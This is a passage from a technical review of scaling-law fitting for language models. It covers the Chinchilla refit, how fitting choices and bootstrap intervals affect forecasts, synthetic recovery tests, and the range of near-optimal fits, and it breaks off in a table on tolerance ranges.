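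This method limits the choice of objective, because step 3 requires squared errors in the loss itself, not Huber errors in its logarithm. On 217 runs from the Chinchilla ladder, Czech and colleagues estimated a floor of 1.905 with squared errors in the loss and 1.893 with squared errors in its logarithm. Another program with a Huber objective gave 1.827. Squared errors in the loss are the natural choice if the noise is Gaussian and equally large at every scale. Czech and colleagues found no strong evidence against equal noise in most of the six real experiments they examined, though they usually removed outliers before fitting.

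Noise can leave both exponents uncertain even when the condition number is low, because the condition number only compares the curvature in one direction with that in another. Variable projection makes the best fit easier to find, but tests on known laws are needed to measure how close that fit comes to the true law.

### The replication of the Chinchilla fit

The best-known fitting error is in the Chinchilla paper. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat its Approach 3 without the original data. A chart in the paper plotted each run by size and compute and coloured it by loss. From the positions and colours in the chart's file, they recovered 245 runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01. They excluded five runs with extremely little data for their size and refitted the law to the other 240.

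| Constant | Original fit | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The refit matched the recovered runs much better than the published formula did, and most of the difference came from rounding. The paper printed β as 0.28, while comments in its source file gave 0.2849. Because β is an exponent on the number of tokens, a small rounding error matters when that number is large. For 10¹¹ tokens, the rounded value makes the data term 13% too large and adds about 0.04 to the predicted loss, twice the variation between seeds.

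Even the unrounded constants in the table fit significantly worse than the refit, because the original optimizer stopped too early. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the Huber errors over the runs instead of summing them. Averaging doesn't move the minimum, but it divides every slope by the number of runs, and the slopes became so small that L-BFGS stopped before reaching the minimum. One of the paper's lead authors later confirmed this explanation.

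The most conspicuous problem was the confidence interval. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of the best N, while Besiroglu and colleagues' interval was about 50 times as wide. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so matching the reported precision would take about 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. Early stopping also explains the narrow interval. They calculated it by refitting the law to many subsets of the data, and each time the optimizer barely moved from where it started.

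These errors changed the recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with 20. The refit gives about 20, in line with Approaches 1 and 2. The errors also changed the predicted loss. At Chinchilla's size and data, the original constants give 1.92 and the refitted ones 1.97. With 100 times the parameters and 100 times the tokens, they give 1.75 and 1.85.

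Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that Approach 3 disagreed with the other two, and they attributed this to curvature in how the best model size grows with compute. Such curvature would have been evidence of a changing regime. But most of the disagreement disappeared once the optimizer ran to convergence, so a forecaster who sees signs of a new regime should first check that the fit has converged.

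Even a converged fit can depend heavily on a few runs. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five excluded runs back, β rose from 0.366 to 0.452 and the loss floor from 1.82 to 1.89. Their main fit also leaves a wide range for the best ratio of training tokens to parameters, from 4 to 40 at 10²⁶ operations or more.

### What other studies leave out

Besiroglu and colleagues could find these faults because Hoffmann and colleagues had described their procedure in detail, which many studies don't do. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which quantified a scaling law. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 provided the measured scores or the trained models. Fifteen didn't explain how they had counted parameters or compute. Among the papers that gave the number of data points behind each law, most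 used fewer than 50.

To see how much the missing details matter, Li and colleagues refitted laws while changing one choice at a time. They did this on the recovered Chinchilla runs, on Porian and colleagues' models of 5 to 901 million parameters, and on their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters.

| Choice | What happened when they changed it |
|---|---|
| Form of the law | Forcing α = β brought the fit close to the published Chinchilla law on all three datasets. With separate exponents, only the Porian data gave a similar result. |
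| Learning rate | The law changed dramatically between several fixed rates and a rate tuned for each run. |
| Model sizes | Leaving out models above about 100 million parameters caused a major shift in the best ratio of tokens to parameters. |
| Tokens per parameter | Above 10²² operations, runs with ratios up to 18 gave a best ratio below 18, and runs with ratios from 22 gave one above 22. |
| Counting embeddings | Leaving them out of N changed the law for the Porian data, increasingly so at large scale. Leaving them out of C made little difference. |
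| Mid-training losses | Including them sometimes made the fit more stable, but not reliably. |
| Starting points | On the Chinchilla data, starting from the published constants led back to nearly the same law, although the full grid found a lower error. |
| Objective | The laws varied less than with most other choices, but still recommended a wide range of model and data sizes. |
| Optimizer | Most settings agreed, and the exceptions followed no clear pattern. |

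Kaplan's law fared worst. Whatever they changed, their fits of it put the best amount of training data at a single data point.

The refits show how unstable the procedure is, but not which choices are right. Li and colleagues judged their laws mainly by comparing them with published ones, and the published Chinchilla constants came from a failed search, so a fit that differs from them may well be better. The result for tokens per parameter is easier to interpret. If a ladder doesn't include the best ratio, the fit tends to place the optimum within the range it does include. Li and colleagues recommend training on a wide range of ratios, fitting few constants at a time and trying many starting points, but they warn that none of this guarantees a good law.

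### Bootstrap intervals and what they leave out

Most studies that report the uncertainty of a fit use the bootstrap. The standard version refits the law to hundreds or thousands of resampled datasets. Each has as many runs as the original, drawn from it with replacement, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. The middle 90% of the resulting values for a constant or forecast forms a 90% interval. Besiroglu and colleagues used 4,000 resampled datasets.

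The search for the best fit has to succeed on every resampled dataset, or the confidence interval will be too narrow, as it was for Chinchilla. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) guards against this by searching from the whole grid of starting points for each of 1,000 resampled datasets. Starting each refit from the original solution is faster, but if the optimizer stops too soon, the refits will agree only because they have stayed close to that solution.

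Some studies instead refit the law to subsets of the runs. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) drew 90% of the runs without replacement, 100 times, and took the narrow intervals as a sign that the estimates were stable. But any two of these subsets share most of their runs, so their fits tend to agree. For a simple average, the spread between 90% subsets is about a third of the true standard error, and a fitted constant should behave similarly when there are many runs. These intervals need to be widened before they are used as confidence intervals.

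Another version keeps the scales of the runs fixed and resamples the residuals, the gaps between the measured losses and the fitted curve. It adds the resampled residuals to the curve to create artificial losses, then refits the law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) does this 4,000 times for some of its laws, randomly altering the residuals each time. *M3* (2026), which fits the Chinchilla law to 20 models of financial market data, uses 2,000 repetitions and gets a 90% interval of 5.07 to 5.53 for the floor. It states that this interval assumes the form of the law and, with only one run per configuration, doesn't capture the variation between repeated training runs.

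The assumption about the law's form matters most for extrapolation. A bootstrap refits the same formula each time, so it can measure uncertainty in the constants but can't test whether the formula is right. In the earlier example, the forecaster fits a pure power law to four runs from a law with a floor of 1.5. At C = 10⁹, the fitted law predicts a loss of 1.41. If the noise in each loss has a standard deviation of 0.02, the uncertainty in the constants gives a 90% interval of about 1.36 to 1.46, well below the true loss of 1.88.

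With 16 runs at each scale instead of one, the interval shrinks to about 1.40 to 1.42 but is still centred on the wrong value. Averaging the runs at each scale would start to reveal that the measured losses bend away from a straight line on log-log axes. The forecaster would have to look for that bend in the residuals, because the width of the interval doesn't show it.

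## When the right family is fitted, how often is the true law recovered?

Even with the right formula and a sound optimizer, a forecast can be wrong because noise in the runs shifts the fitted constants. Synthetic tests can measure how often this happens, but the answer depends heavily on how the researcher sets up the test, so the set-up needs to be examined before any result.

### The parts of a synthetic test

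To measure how often a fit recovers the true law, a researcher has to choose the law that generates the losses, the noise, the range of scales in the ladder, the extrapolation factor, the number of trials, and what counts as success. A small example shows how much these choices matter. It uses the compute law from the first section, L = 1.69 + 1,056·C^(−0.155), with one run at each of 10¹⁷, 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations. Each loss has added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, about the variation between seeds. A least-squares fit estimates all three constants and forecasts the loss at 10²⁴, where the true loss is 1.891. A forecast within 1% counts as correct.

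To first order in the noise, the forecasts scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.051, so 29% of them succeed. Each of the other rows changes one choice.

| Set-up | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Base case | 29% |
| Noise of 0.01 | 55% |
| Noise of 0.05 | 12% |
| Five runs between 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ | roughly 10% |
| Forecast at 10²² | 53% |
| Tolerance of 5% | 94% |
| True floor given to the method | 99% |

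The method and the true law are the same in every row, and the fitted family is always the right one.

The last row has the largest effect. Zhao and Ren illustrate extrapolation with synthetic runs that have a fixed floor, and their 90% band widens with distance from the ladder. It would widen much faster if they also had to estimate the floor, which Lourie and colleagues found varies greatly between samples of real runs.

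The 5% tolerance is lenient because it is measured against the total loss. At 10²⁴ operations, the excess loss, which is the part that scale can still reduce, is only 0.20, and 5% of the total loss is nearly half of that. Applying the same tolerance to the excess loss would give a much lower recovery rate from the same fits.

The generating law can favour one method over another, as it does for the parabolas below. Using several laws guards against this and takes little extra work. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026), for example, lists two sets of constants for its synthetic Chinchilla data, the original and the refit, which have different floors and data exponents. The form of the noise also matters, since equal Gaussian noise suits least squares and a few failed runs would suit the Huber objective.

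More trials make the reported recovery rate more precise. If the true rate is 29%, the estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points with ten trials and about 3 with 256. But the worst error tends to grow with the number of trials, so it is hard to compare across tests of different sizes.

### Parabolas fitted to a lopsided valley

Czech and colleagues began with Approach 2, which fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget. They generated noise-free losses at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ operations, with 15 model sizes at each, and extrapolated the best number of training tokens to 10²⁴ operations. With equal exponents for parameters and data, the method was exact. They then tried the Chinchilla exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, and a more unequal pair, 0.465 and 0.155.

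The table gives the errors in the best number of tokens, from an earlier web version of the study by Czech and colleagues. A range of ±4× means the sampled sizes run from a quarter of the central size to four times that size. In the "offset" columns, the runs at every budget centre on three times the best number of tokens. In the "drift" columns, the centre equals the best number at the smallest budget and moves gradually to three times the best number at the largest.

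| Range | Chinchilla, centred | Chinchilla, offset | Chinchilla, drift | Lopsided, centred | Lopsided, offset | Lopsided, drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±2× | −0.3% | +7.1% | +11.6% | −1.7% | +19.2% | +34.6% |
| ±4× | −1.3% | +5.7% | +9.8% | −6.5% | +14.4% | +30.0% |
| ±8× | −2.9% | +3.4% | +6.9% | −13.9% | +7.0% | +23.0% |
| ±16× | −5.1% | +0.2% | +3.1% | −23.1% | −2.4% | +14.0% |

The centred errors come from the shape of the valley. Let w be ln(N/N*), where N* is the true best number of parameters. Near the optimum, the extra loss at fixed compute is proportional to

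w²·[1 − (α − β)·w/3]

The term in brackets makes one side of the curve steeper than the other unless α = β. A parabola is symmetric about its lowest point, so fitting one shifts the estimated minimum towards the gentler side. With 15 evenly spaced sizes from N*/k to k·N*, the shift in ln N is approximately 0.114·(α − β)·(ln k)². For the Chinchilla exponents and k = 16, the shift is 0.052, so the fit overestimates the optimal number of parameters by 5.4% and underestimates the optimal number of tokens by 5.1%.

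Because compute doesn't appear in that expression, the fitted exponent is still correct. The width of the range appears squared, so sampling a wider range increases the error here. More runs of the same kind won't help, since there is no noise to average out.

The error looks smaller when a study reports it in the fitted intercept, because the intercept is a logarithm. The 4.1% intercept error from the first section corresponds to the 5.1% error in tokens. For the lopsided law, an 8.5% intercept error corresponds to a 23% error in tokens.

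Badly centred runs cause a separate problem, even when the exponents are equal. If the range is narrow, few runs fall near the true optimum, so the parabola is poorly constrained there. A constant offset doesn't change the fitted exponent, but an offset that drifts with compute does. The bias from poor centring can cancel the bias from the valley's shape, and nearly does for Chinchilla at ±16× with an offset, but a forecaster can't arrange this without knowing the true optimum.

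These conditions are partly realistic. Czech and colleagues point to published ladders for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek in which the runs visibly miss the centre of the valley by amounts that differ between budgets, though they don't quantify the misses. Their survey of published laws also includes exponent ratios near 3, with 2.7 for one web-text dataset and 3.4 for one family of protein models. The rest of the lopsided law is far from practice. At 10²⁴ operations, its best run would train a model of 3.7 million parameters on 45 quadrillion tokens, so the errors of 23% and 35% are best read as results of a stress test.

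### What a wrong allocation costs

An error in the number of tokens matters only to the extent that it raises the loss. Czech and colleagues express this increase as wasted compute. The compute budget C and the forecast number of tokens D together fix the model size at C/(6D), and they compute the loss of that run from the assumed law. They then find the smaller budget that would reach the same loss with the best split between model size and tokens. The wasted compute is the difference between the two budgets.

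Loss changes little near the optimal token count, so even large errors in that count waste little compute. Under the law with equal exponents of 0.31, training on 60% too many tokens raises the excess loss by about 1.1%, which is equivalent to wasting 6.6% of the compute budget. By the same conversion, the worst centred error for Chinchilla, 5.1%, wastes about 0.1% of the compute, and the errors of 23% and 35% for the lopsided law waste about 2% and 3%.

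For Llama 3, they extracted the data for the published runs from a chart and fitted both Approach 2 and the whole loss surface. The Approach 2 parabolas gave 0.537 as the exponent for the best number of tokens, the value Meta reported, which suggests that they extracted the data accurately. The estimate of waste in the first section, 6.5% of the compute or $1.4 million, comes from comparing the two fits at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Its 90% bootstrap interval is $412,000 to $2.9 million, or roughly 2% to 14% of the compute.

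The percentage is more reliable than the dollar figure, which assumes $2 an hour for an H100 chip running at half its peak speed. The amounts imply that the whole run cost about $21 million and that each chip performed about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is close to the H100's full speed in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. At half that speed, the waste would cost about twice as much.

Both figures measure error against another law fitted to the same runs, not against a known truth, and the interval doesn't allow for the possibility that this law is wrong. Some evidence supports the law. When Czech and colleagues removed runs far from the centre and budgets with too little curvature, the parabolas moved almost all the way to the surface fitted to the unfiltered data. But on the Chinchilla ladder, similar filtering cut the estimated waste at 5.8 × 10²³ operations from 37.9% to 12.5%, which left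 a sizeable disagreement.

They also simulated the waste, generating noise-free runs from published surfaces with a ±2× range and drift to three times the optimum. At the Llama 3 budget, the Llama surface gave a waste of only 0.2%, because its exponents are nearly equal. The real Llama runs must therefore have had problems that this simulation didn't reproduce. Waste was higher for two multimodal laws with less equal exponents, at 8.0% for SODA (interleaved audio and text) and 10.1% for Sparse-NMM (a multimodal mixture-of-experts model).

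### Direct fits without noise

Fitting all five constants directly avoids the parabola. Czech and colleagues tested whether optimizers could recover the constants from data that followed the law exactly. They ran six configurations on three laws and 20 sampling ranges, for 60 fits per configuration. Variable projection with a local optimizer recovered every constant to within about 10⁻⁷%. The ordinary five-constant search had errors of around 10⁻⁵% with exact gradients and around 10⁻³% with numerical estimates of them. All of these errors are negligible for forecasting.

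The earlier web version by Czech and colleagues reported much worse results for the five-constant search. On the same three kinds of law, also with 20 ranges and no noise, errors reached 5% in α and 30% in A with exact gradients, and 2,334% in A with numerical gradients. The later paper ran the direct and the projected searches from 1,024 starting points each. Whatever combination of settings made the difference, a result for "the direct fit" evidently applies only to the implementation tested.

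The web version also counted fits that the software reported as failed, including 20 of 60 for one variant of variable projection. In some failures of this kind, the optimizer had already reached the true minimum but couldn't confirm it. The published errors cover only the fits that the software accepted, which can make a method look more accurate than it is if its bad fits tend to be rejected. The same problem can affect bootstrap intervals when a study drops failed refits, as *On the origin of neural scaling laws* does. A recovery rate avoids this problem if it includes every trial and each trial is judged by its forecast.

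### Direct fits with noise

Czech and colleagues deliberately made their main noisy test hard. They used the lopsided law, a ±8× range and drifting centres, and added Gaussian noise of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 to each loss. Each ladder had two, three or four compute budgets, with 4, 8, 16 or 32 runs at each budget. They drew the noise 256 times for each combination, which gave 9,216 fits per method.

They scored estimates of the exponent that relates the optimal number of parameters to compute. Its true value is 0.25. The last column below shows how the worst error would affect a forecast at 10²⁴ operations, assuming the fitted line is exactly right at 10²¹.

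| Method | Largest relative error | Largest absolute error | Best model size at 10²⁴ off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parabolas (Approach 2) | 716% | 1.79 | about 230,000 |
| Direct fit, one random start | 296% | 0.74 | about 170 |
| Direct fit, grid of starts, squared errors in the loss | 74% | 0.19 | 3.6 |
| Direct fit, grid of starts, log-sum-exp form, errors in log loss | 44% | 0.11 | 2.1 |
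| Variable projection | 34% | 0.09 | 1.8 |

The worst parabola fit must have put the exponent near either −1.5 or 2.0. If more parameters and more data both help, the exponent has to lie between 0 and 1, so any forecaster would reject that fit. An error of 74% is more dangerous because it gives an exponent of about 0.07 or 0.44, neither of which is obviously absurd.

Typical errors differ much less among the good methods than maximum errors do. Czech and colleagues plot the typical errors as geometric means and describe them in words. Variable projection was about as accurate as the two direct fits with a grid of starts. Of the two direct fits, the one using squared errors in the loss had a slightly lower typical error but a clearly higher maximum, which they attribute to its lack of the log-sum-exp form. They stress the maximum because a forecaster runs the study only once and can't average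 out a very large error. However, a maximum over 9,216 fits can come from a single unlucky ladder.

None of these figures is a recovery rate, but the maximum error implies one. All 9,216 variable-projection fits came within 34% of the true exponent, so the recovery rate at that tolerance is 100%. We can't tell from the maximum how many came within 5%. The test also scores only the exponent for the split between parameters and data, so a fit could get that exponent right but the floor wrong, and therefore forecast the wrong loss.

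The main test also used severe noise, from 0.05 to 0.2. In a separate test, the team matched the noise to the scatter in real experiments and got levels of 0.01 to 0.05. The main test's smallest ladders have only eight runs for fitting five constants. A developer with a few dozen clean runs should therefore expect smaller errors than the table shows.

The test favored the direct fits in two other ways. Each used the exact family that had generated the data, and the equal Gaussian noise suited variable projection, which minimizes squared errors in the loss. Mlodozeniec and Frei report anecdotally that fits that minimize errors in the log of the loss extrapolate better, so the small advantage of variable projection in the simulation may not hold on real ladders.

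In a separate test with realistic noise, Czech and colleagues fitted parabolas to perfectly centred runs with equal exponents, where Approach 2 has no bias. They used three, five or seven budgets with 21 to 41 runs at each. Approach 2's exponent estimates still had about eight times the variance of those from direct fits or variable projection. Their spread was therefore about 2.8 times as wide, and a developer would need roughly eight times as many runs to compensate.

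That result goes against the usual reason for choosing parabolas, which is that they supposedly need little data. Approach 2 estimates three constants for each budget and two more for the final line, so it estimates 17 when there are five budgets. The direct fit estimates five constants and uses all the runs for each.

### Other tests with a known family

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) fits one statistical law across many families of language models. It tests the method on data simulated from that same law, with 100, 150 or 200 families, and reports interval coverage but not error sizes. The 95% intervals for the main coefficients contained the true values about 95% of the time. With 100 families, coverage for some coefficients was slightly above 95% because the standard errors were a little too large. Intervals for the other constants were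 less reliable, with some too wide and others too narrow.

So interval methods can achieve their stated coverage when the family is right and there are many observations. However, these intervals are for the law's constants, and the simulation doesn't test forecasts far beyond the data. It also has far more independent units than a typical scaling ladder has compute budgets.

A study from outside AI comes closest to a proper success rate. *Detectability limits of scaling laws* (2026) examines how long one must observe a population to distinguish between two possible values of the exponent that describes how a quantity, such as income, grows with size. It runs 500 simulations at each setting and counts a simulation as successful when the estimated exponent is more than two standard errors from the rival value. The tests include distinguishing 1.15 from 1 and the harder case of distinguishing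 1.05 from 1. In each test, the share of successful simulations passed one half at the length of record the theory had predicted.

If the true gap is exactly two standard errors, the estimated gap is as likely to fall above that threshold as below it, so a record that is just "long enough" by this criterion should still fail half the time. Succeeding nine times in ten requires a true gap of about 3.3 standard errors. The gap between 1.05 and 1 is a third of the gap between 1.15 and 1, so resolving it equally often requires a standard error one third as large.

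Recovery can also fail because the fitted exponent and the theoretical one describe different ranges of compute. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (2025) compares exponents measured by the envelope method, Approach 1, with exponents derived from theory, for 84 settings of a toy problem. It gives reasons not to expect perfect agreement. Loss curves are noisy, and the model sizes come in steps. Earlier work on the problem had also found that the local exponent keeps changing with compute well beyond the scale of practical experiments, which better data wouldn't fix. An exponent fitted at practical scales may be accurate there and still differ from the one that eventually holds.

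## Why do fits of nearly equal quality forecast differently?

Noise changes the fitted constants from one ladder to the next, even when the forecaster has the right formula. If the forecaster also knows the floor, the resulting forecast error is fairly small and can be calculated with ordinary regression theory. Forecasts disagree much more when the forecaster has to estimate the floor too, because very different combinations of floor and exponent can then match the same runs.

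### Sampling error with a known floor

When the floor is known, the forecaster only has to fit a straight line to the log excess loss. Let u be the logarithm of scale, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in log excess loss, which the formula below assumes is the same for all n runs. A least-squares line then forecasts the log excess at a new scale u* with variance

σ²·[1/n + (u* − ū)²/Σ(uᵢ − ū)²]

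where ū is the average of the uᵢ. The first term is the uncertainty in the line's height at the middle of the ladder. The second comes from the uncertainty in its slope, which matters more the further the forecast is from the middle.

With five runs one decade apart, u is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in base-10 logarithms, the average is 2, and the squared deviations from it sum to 10. At the last run, the variance of the fitted curve is (0.2 + 0.4)σ², so its standard error is about 0.77σ. Three decades further on, at u* = 7, the variance is (0.2 + 2.5)σ² and the standard error is about 1.64σ. A thousandfold extrapolation therefore only about doubles the standard error. Predicting the result of one new run at u* = 7, rather than the height of the curve, adds that run's own noise and raises the standard error to 1.92σ.

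Lourie and colleagues write the same kind of forecast as a weighted sum of the measurements, which shows where its error comes from. For the forecast at u* = 7, the weights from the smallest run to the largest are −0.8, −0.3, 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2, and their squares sum to 2.7. If the largest run's excess loss is measured 1% too high, the forecast rises by 1.2%. The same error in the smallest run lowers the forecast by 0.8%, because it makes the fitted line steeper.

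If σ is 0.02, or 2% of the excess loss, the standard error three orders of magnitude out is 3.3% of the excess. In the worked law from the first section, L = 1.69 + 1,056·C^(−0.155), the excess at 10²⁴ operations is 0.20, so the forecast would typically be off by less than 0.01 in a loss of 1.89.

### What happens when the floor is free

Forecasters seldom know the loss floor, E, in advance. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* points out that fitting a line to the excess loss requires an extremely accurate value of E, and usually the only way to get one is to fit the total loss first. The paper fits loss against model size for six models from Pythia, a public family of language models that all trained on 300 billion tokens. Including a floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. It also cut the mean squared error almost tenfold, which is good evidence that the law needs a floor,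 though the floor's value is harder to determine.

The five-run example from the previous section, with noise of 0.02 in each loss, shows how much harder. To first order in the noise, the standard errors of the predicted loss are:

| Compute | Floor known | Floor fitted |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ (largest run) | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.007 | 0.051 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.091 |

If the loss floor is known, the error in the forecast loss shrinks at large scale because the excess loss above the floor shrinks. If the floor has to be fitted, the forecast error grows towards the error in the estimated floor. Compared with knowing the floor, fitting it makes the forecast less than twice as uncertain at the top of the ladder, but about seven times as uncertain at a scale 1,000 times larger.

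The extra uncertainty arises because changes in the floor and the exponent can offset each other. A higher floor leaves less excess loss to fit, and a steeper exponent can then reproduce almost the same losses. The table compares the true law with two others whose amplitudes A were adjusted to match the ladder.

| Floor | Exponent | Largest gap from the true law on the ladder | Loss at 10²⁴ | Compute for a loss of 1.9 |
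|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 0.145 | 0.013 | 1.845 | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| 1.69 (true) | 0.155 | 0 | 1.891 | 7.6 × 10²³ |
| 1.78 | 0.166 | 0.015 | 1.943 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ |

Both alternatives differ from the true law by less than the noise in a single run. At 10²⁴ operations, their loss forecasts differ by 0.10, or about 5%. Their estimates of the compute needed to reach a loss of 1.9 differ by a factor of 25. Loss curves are nearly flat at this scale, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute.

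One remedy is to leave the floor out of the fitting error, which *Skaling* does by fitting the differences in loss between pairs of runs. In each pair, one run has at least as much of both resources as the other and a lower loss. The floor is the same for both runs, so subtracting one loss from the other cancels it. Fitting the Chinchilla law this way reduced its error on the furthest extrapolations from 2.46% to 0.79% on one grid of runs and from 5.17% to 3.67% on another.

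The improvement suggests that a poorly determined floor had been distorting the other constants. But some of it may come from the weighting, because pairing the runs also gives more weight to those at the edges of the grid. *Skaling* notes that this extra weight helps when the Chinchilla law doesn't quite describe the whole surface. Forecasting the total loss still requires estimating a floor afterwards and adding it back.

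### Different samples, different floors

Lourie and colleagues found the same instability in real training runs. They took independent samples of 128 runs from a large hyperparameter search on models of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters and fitted a two-variable law to each sample. The runs shared random seeds and differed mainly in hyperparameters, so the samples differed in how close their best settings came to the true optimum. The fitted laws agreed well near the data but diverged further out because their floors varied greatly.

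Small runs can still be useful for forecasting. When they fitted the law to their full search, it predicted the best losses of models eight times larger than any in the fit with a typical error of about 0.0045 bits per character, calculated from their mean squared error. They warn about extrapolating much further, because comparing two extrapolated laws eventually becomes a comparison of two estimated loss floors. They consider those estimates unreliable until the loss has begun to level off within the ladder.

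They compared transformers with normalization before each block (pre-norm) and after it (post-norm). Post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm somewhere beyond the tested sizes when they gave each design its own floor, but pre-norm stayed ahead when the designs shared one. Both kinds of fit extrapolated about equally well to held-out models of 134 million parameters, so this check gave little reason to prefer one ranking to the other.

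They recommend pre-norm, partly because it did better throughout the range they tested and was easier to tune. It is reasonable to assume a shared floor if the floor is the entropy of the text, since both designs trained on the same text. But a fitted floor can also stand in for a slower regime beyond the tested range, and the two designs needn't share that regime.

### The full set of good fits

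A fitting program normally reports one law, even when many others fit the ladder almost as well. Mlodozeniec and Frei study every near-optimal fit, meaning any combination of constants whose fitting error is within a chosen tolerance of the minimum. They call the resulting ambiguity a Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for many different models fitting the same data about equally well.

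Their clearest example uses ten synthetic losses at compute levels between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ operations, with 2% noise. They fitted a power law with a floor to these losses twice, using the Huber objective described earlier and a different starting point for each search. The two fitting errors were within 0.12% of each other, and the lower one was within 0.02% of the lowest possible. At 3 × 10²³ operations, 300 times the compute of the largest run, the two fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6. Across all fits within 1% of the lowest error, the predicted loss at that scale ranged from 0.120 to 0.239.

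Mlodozeniec and Frei built this ladder to be ambiguous, so it shows what can happen but not how often. They then fitted the five-constant Chinchilla law to each of four real ladders.

| Ladder | Runs in the fit | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM, models trained on an open web-text dataset | 149 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ to 3.8 × 10²² |
| Delphi, an open suite from the Marin project | 81 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ to 3.6 × 10²⁰ |
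| Chinchilla, read from published charts | 123 | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ |
| Llama 3, read from published charts | 133 | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² |

For each ladder, they ran the usual search from 3,125 starting points and recorded the error of the best fit. They then looked for the two laws that fitted at least as well and gave the highest and lowest forecasts at 300 times the largest compute, for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The two laws differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder, in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

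A 14-fold difference in compute corresponds to a much smaller difference in loss. In the worked law above, increasing compute 14-fold from 10²⁴ operations lowers the loss by 3.6%, from 1.891 to 1.824. A developer choosing a budget to reach a target loss would care about the factor of 14, while one who has already fixed the budget would care about the 3.6%.

Some of the range of forecasts on the real ladders comes from poor optimization. Any law that matched the error of the usual fit counted as good enough, even where that error was far above the lowest possible. A better search would lower the error a law has to match, which would usually narrow the range. But trying more starting points doesn't guarantee a better fit. On the Llama 3 ladder, 32 starting points led to a lower error than 3,125 did, because the finer grid didn't contain the points of the coarser one.

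### How branch and bound checks every fit

Mlodozeniec and Frei obtain their lower bound on the fitting error with branch and bound, a general method that rules out whole ranges of constants at once. For a law in compute alone, they first rewrite the formula as

L = E + G·r^s

where s = ln(C/C_min) and C_min is the compute of the smallest run. G is the excess loss at that smallest run, and r = e^(−α). This is the same family of laws with different labels. Its advantage is that raising E, G or r never lowers the predicted loss at any run in the ladder.

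A box consists of a range for each of the three constants. Setting all three to their lowest values gives the lowest loss that any law in the box can predict for a run, and setting them to their highest values gives the highest. If the measured loss lies outside those limits, every law in the box misses it by at least the distance to the nearer limit.

Suppose a box has E between 1.9 and 2.0, G between 2.3 and 2.5, and α between 0.15 and 0.16. For a run with 10,000 times the compute of the smallest one, the lowest loss that any law in the box predicts is 1.9 + 2.3 × 0.229, or about 2.43. If the measured loss is 2.28, every law in the box overshoots by at least 0.15. Averaging the penalties for these smallest possible misses over all the runs gives a lower bound on the error of any law in the box.

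The search then works as follows:

1. Start with one box that covers all the constants under consideration, and test the laws at its lowest and highest corners.
2. Take the box with the smallest lower bound and cut it in half across its widest side.
3. Test the corners of each half, and keep the best law found so far.
4. Discard any half whose lower bound is no better than the error of that law, since it can't contain an improvement.
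5. Repeat until the best law's error is within the tolerance ε of the smallest lower bound among the remaining boxes.

The bounds start loose because the constants that suit one run may not suit another. They tighten as the boxes shrink, so the search eventually stops.

Mlodozeniec and Frei prove three guarantees for versions of this search. The basic version returns a law whose error is within ε of the lowest possible. They used this guarantee to measure the 2% to 180% shortfall of the usual fits on real ladders, so those figures are certified.

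A second version maps the set of near-optimal fits by returning boxes that together contain every law within ε/2 of the lowest error and no law more than ε above it. For a synthetic three-constant ladder, it examined 17,757 boxes and kept 2,695, in about 11 milliseconds. The set was long and curved, as expected if changing one constant can compensate for changing another.

The third version finds the range of forecasts directly. It examines the boxes with the most extreme predictions first, and stops when the most extreme remaining box contains only laws within ε + η of the lowest error, where η is a small allowance that the user chooses. The resulting interval contains the forecast of every law within ε of the lowest error, and is no wider than the range of forecasts from laws within ε + η.

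They used a variant of this third search to find the range of 0.120 to 0.239 on the synthetic ladder, and each endpoint took at most about a minute. They couldn't do the same for the real ladders, because the usual fits were already within 0.00001 of the lowest error, and certifying a range with such a small allowance required more computing than they had available. In the worst case, the work grows as one over the allowance, raised to the power of the number of constants, so halving the allowance can multiply the work by 8 for three constants and by 32 for five.

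The factors of 14 to 146 come from local searches with 20 starting points. These searches may miss the most extreme laws, so the true range at the same tolerance could be wider.

All three guarantees hold only within the starting box, and only for the chosen formula and measure of error. The method can also use most other measures of error, and many other formulas if they can be rewritten in a similar way.

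### How to read the range

The range of near-optimal forecasts has no probability attached to it, and its width depends on a tolerance that the user chooses. The five-run example makes this concrete. For a least-squares fit of three constants to five runs, the lowest sum of squared errors is about 2σ² on average, where σ is now the noise of 0.02 in each loss. With that minimum, accepting every fit within a given percentage of it produces these ranges at 10²⁴ operations:

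| Tolerance above the lowest error | Range around the best forecast |
|---|---|
| 1% | ±0.007 |
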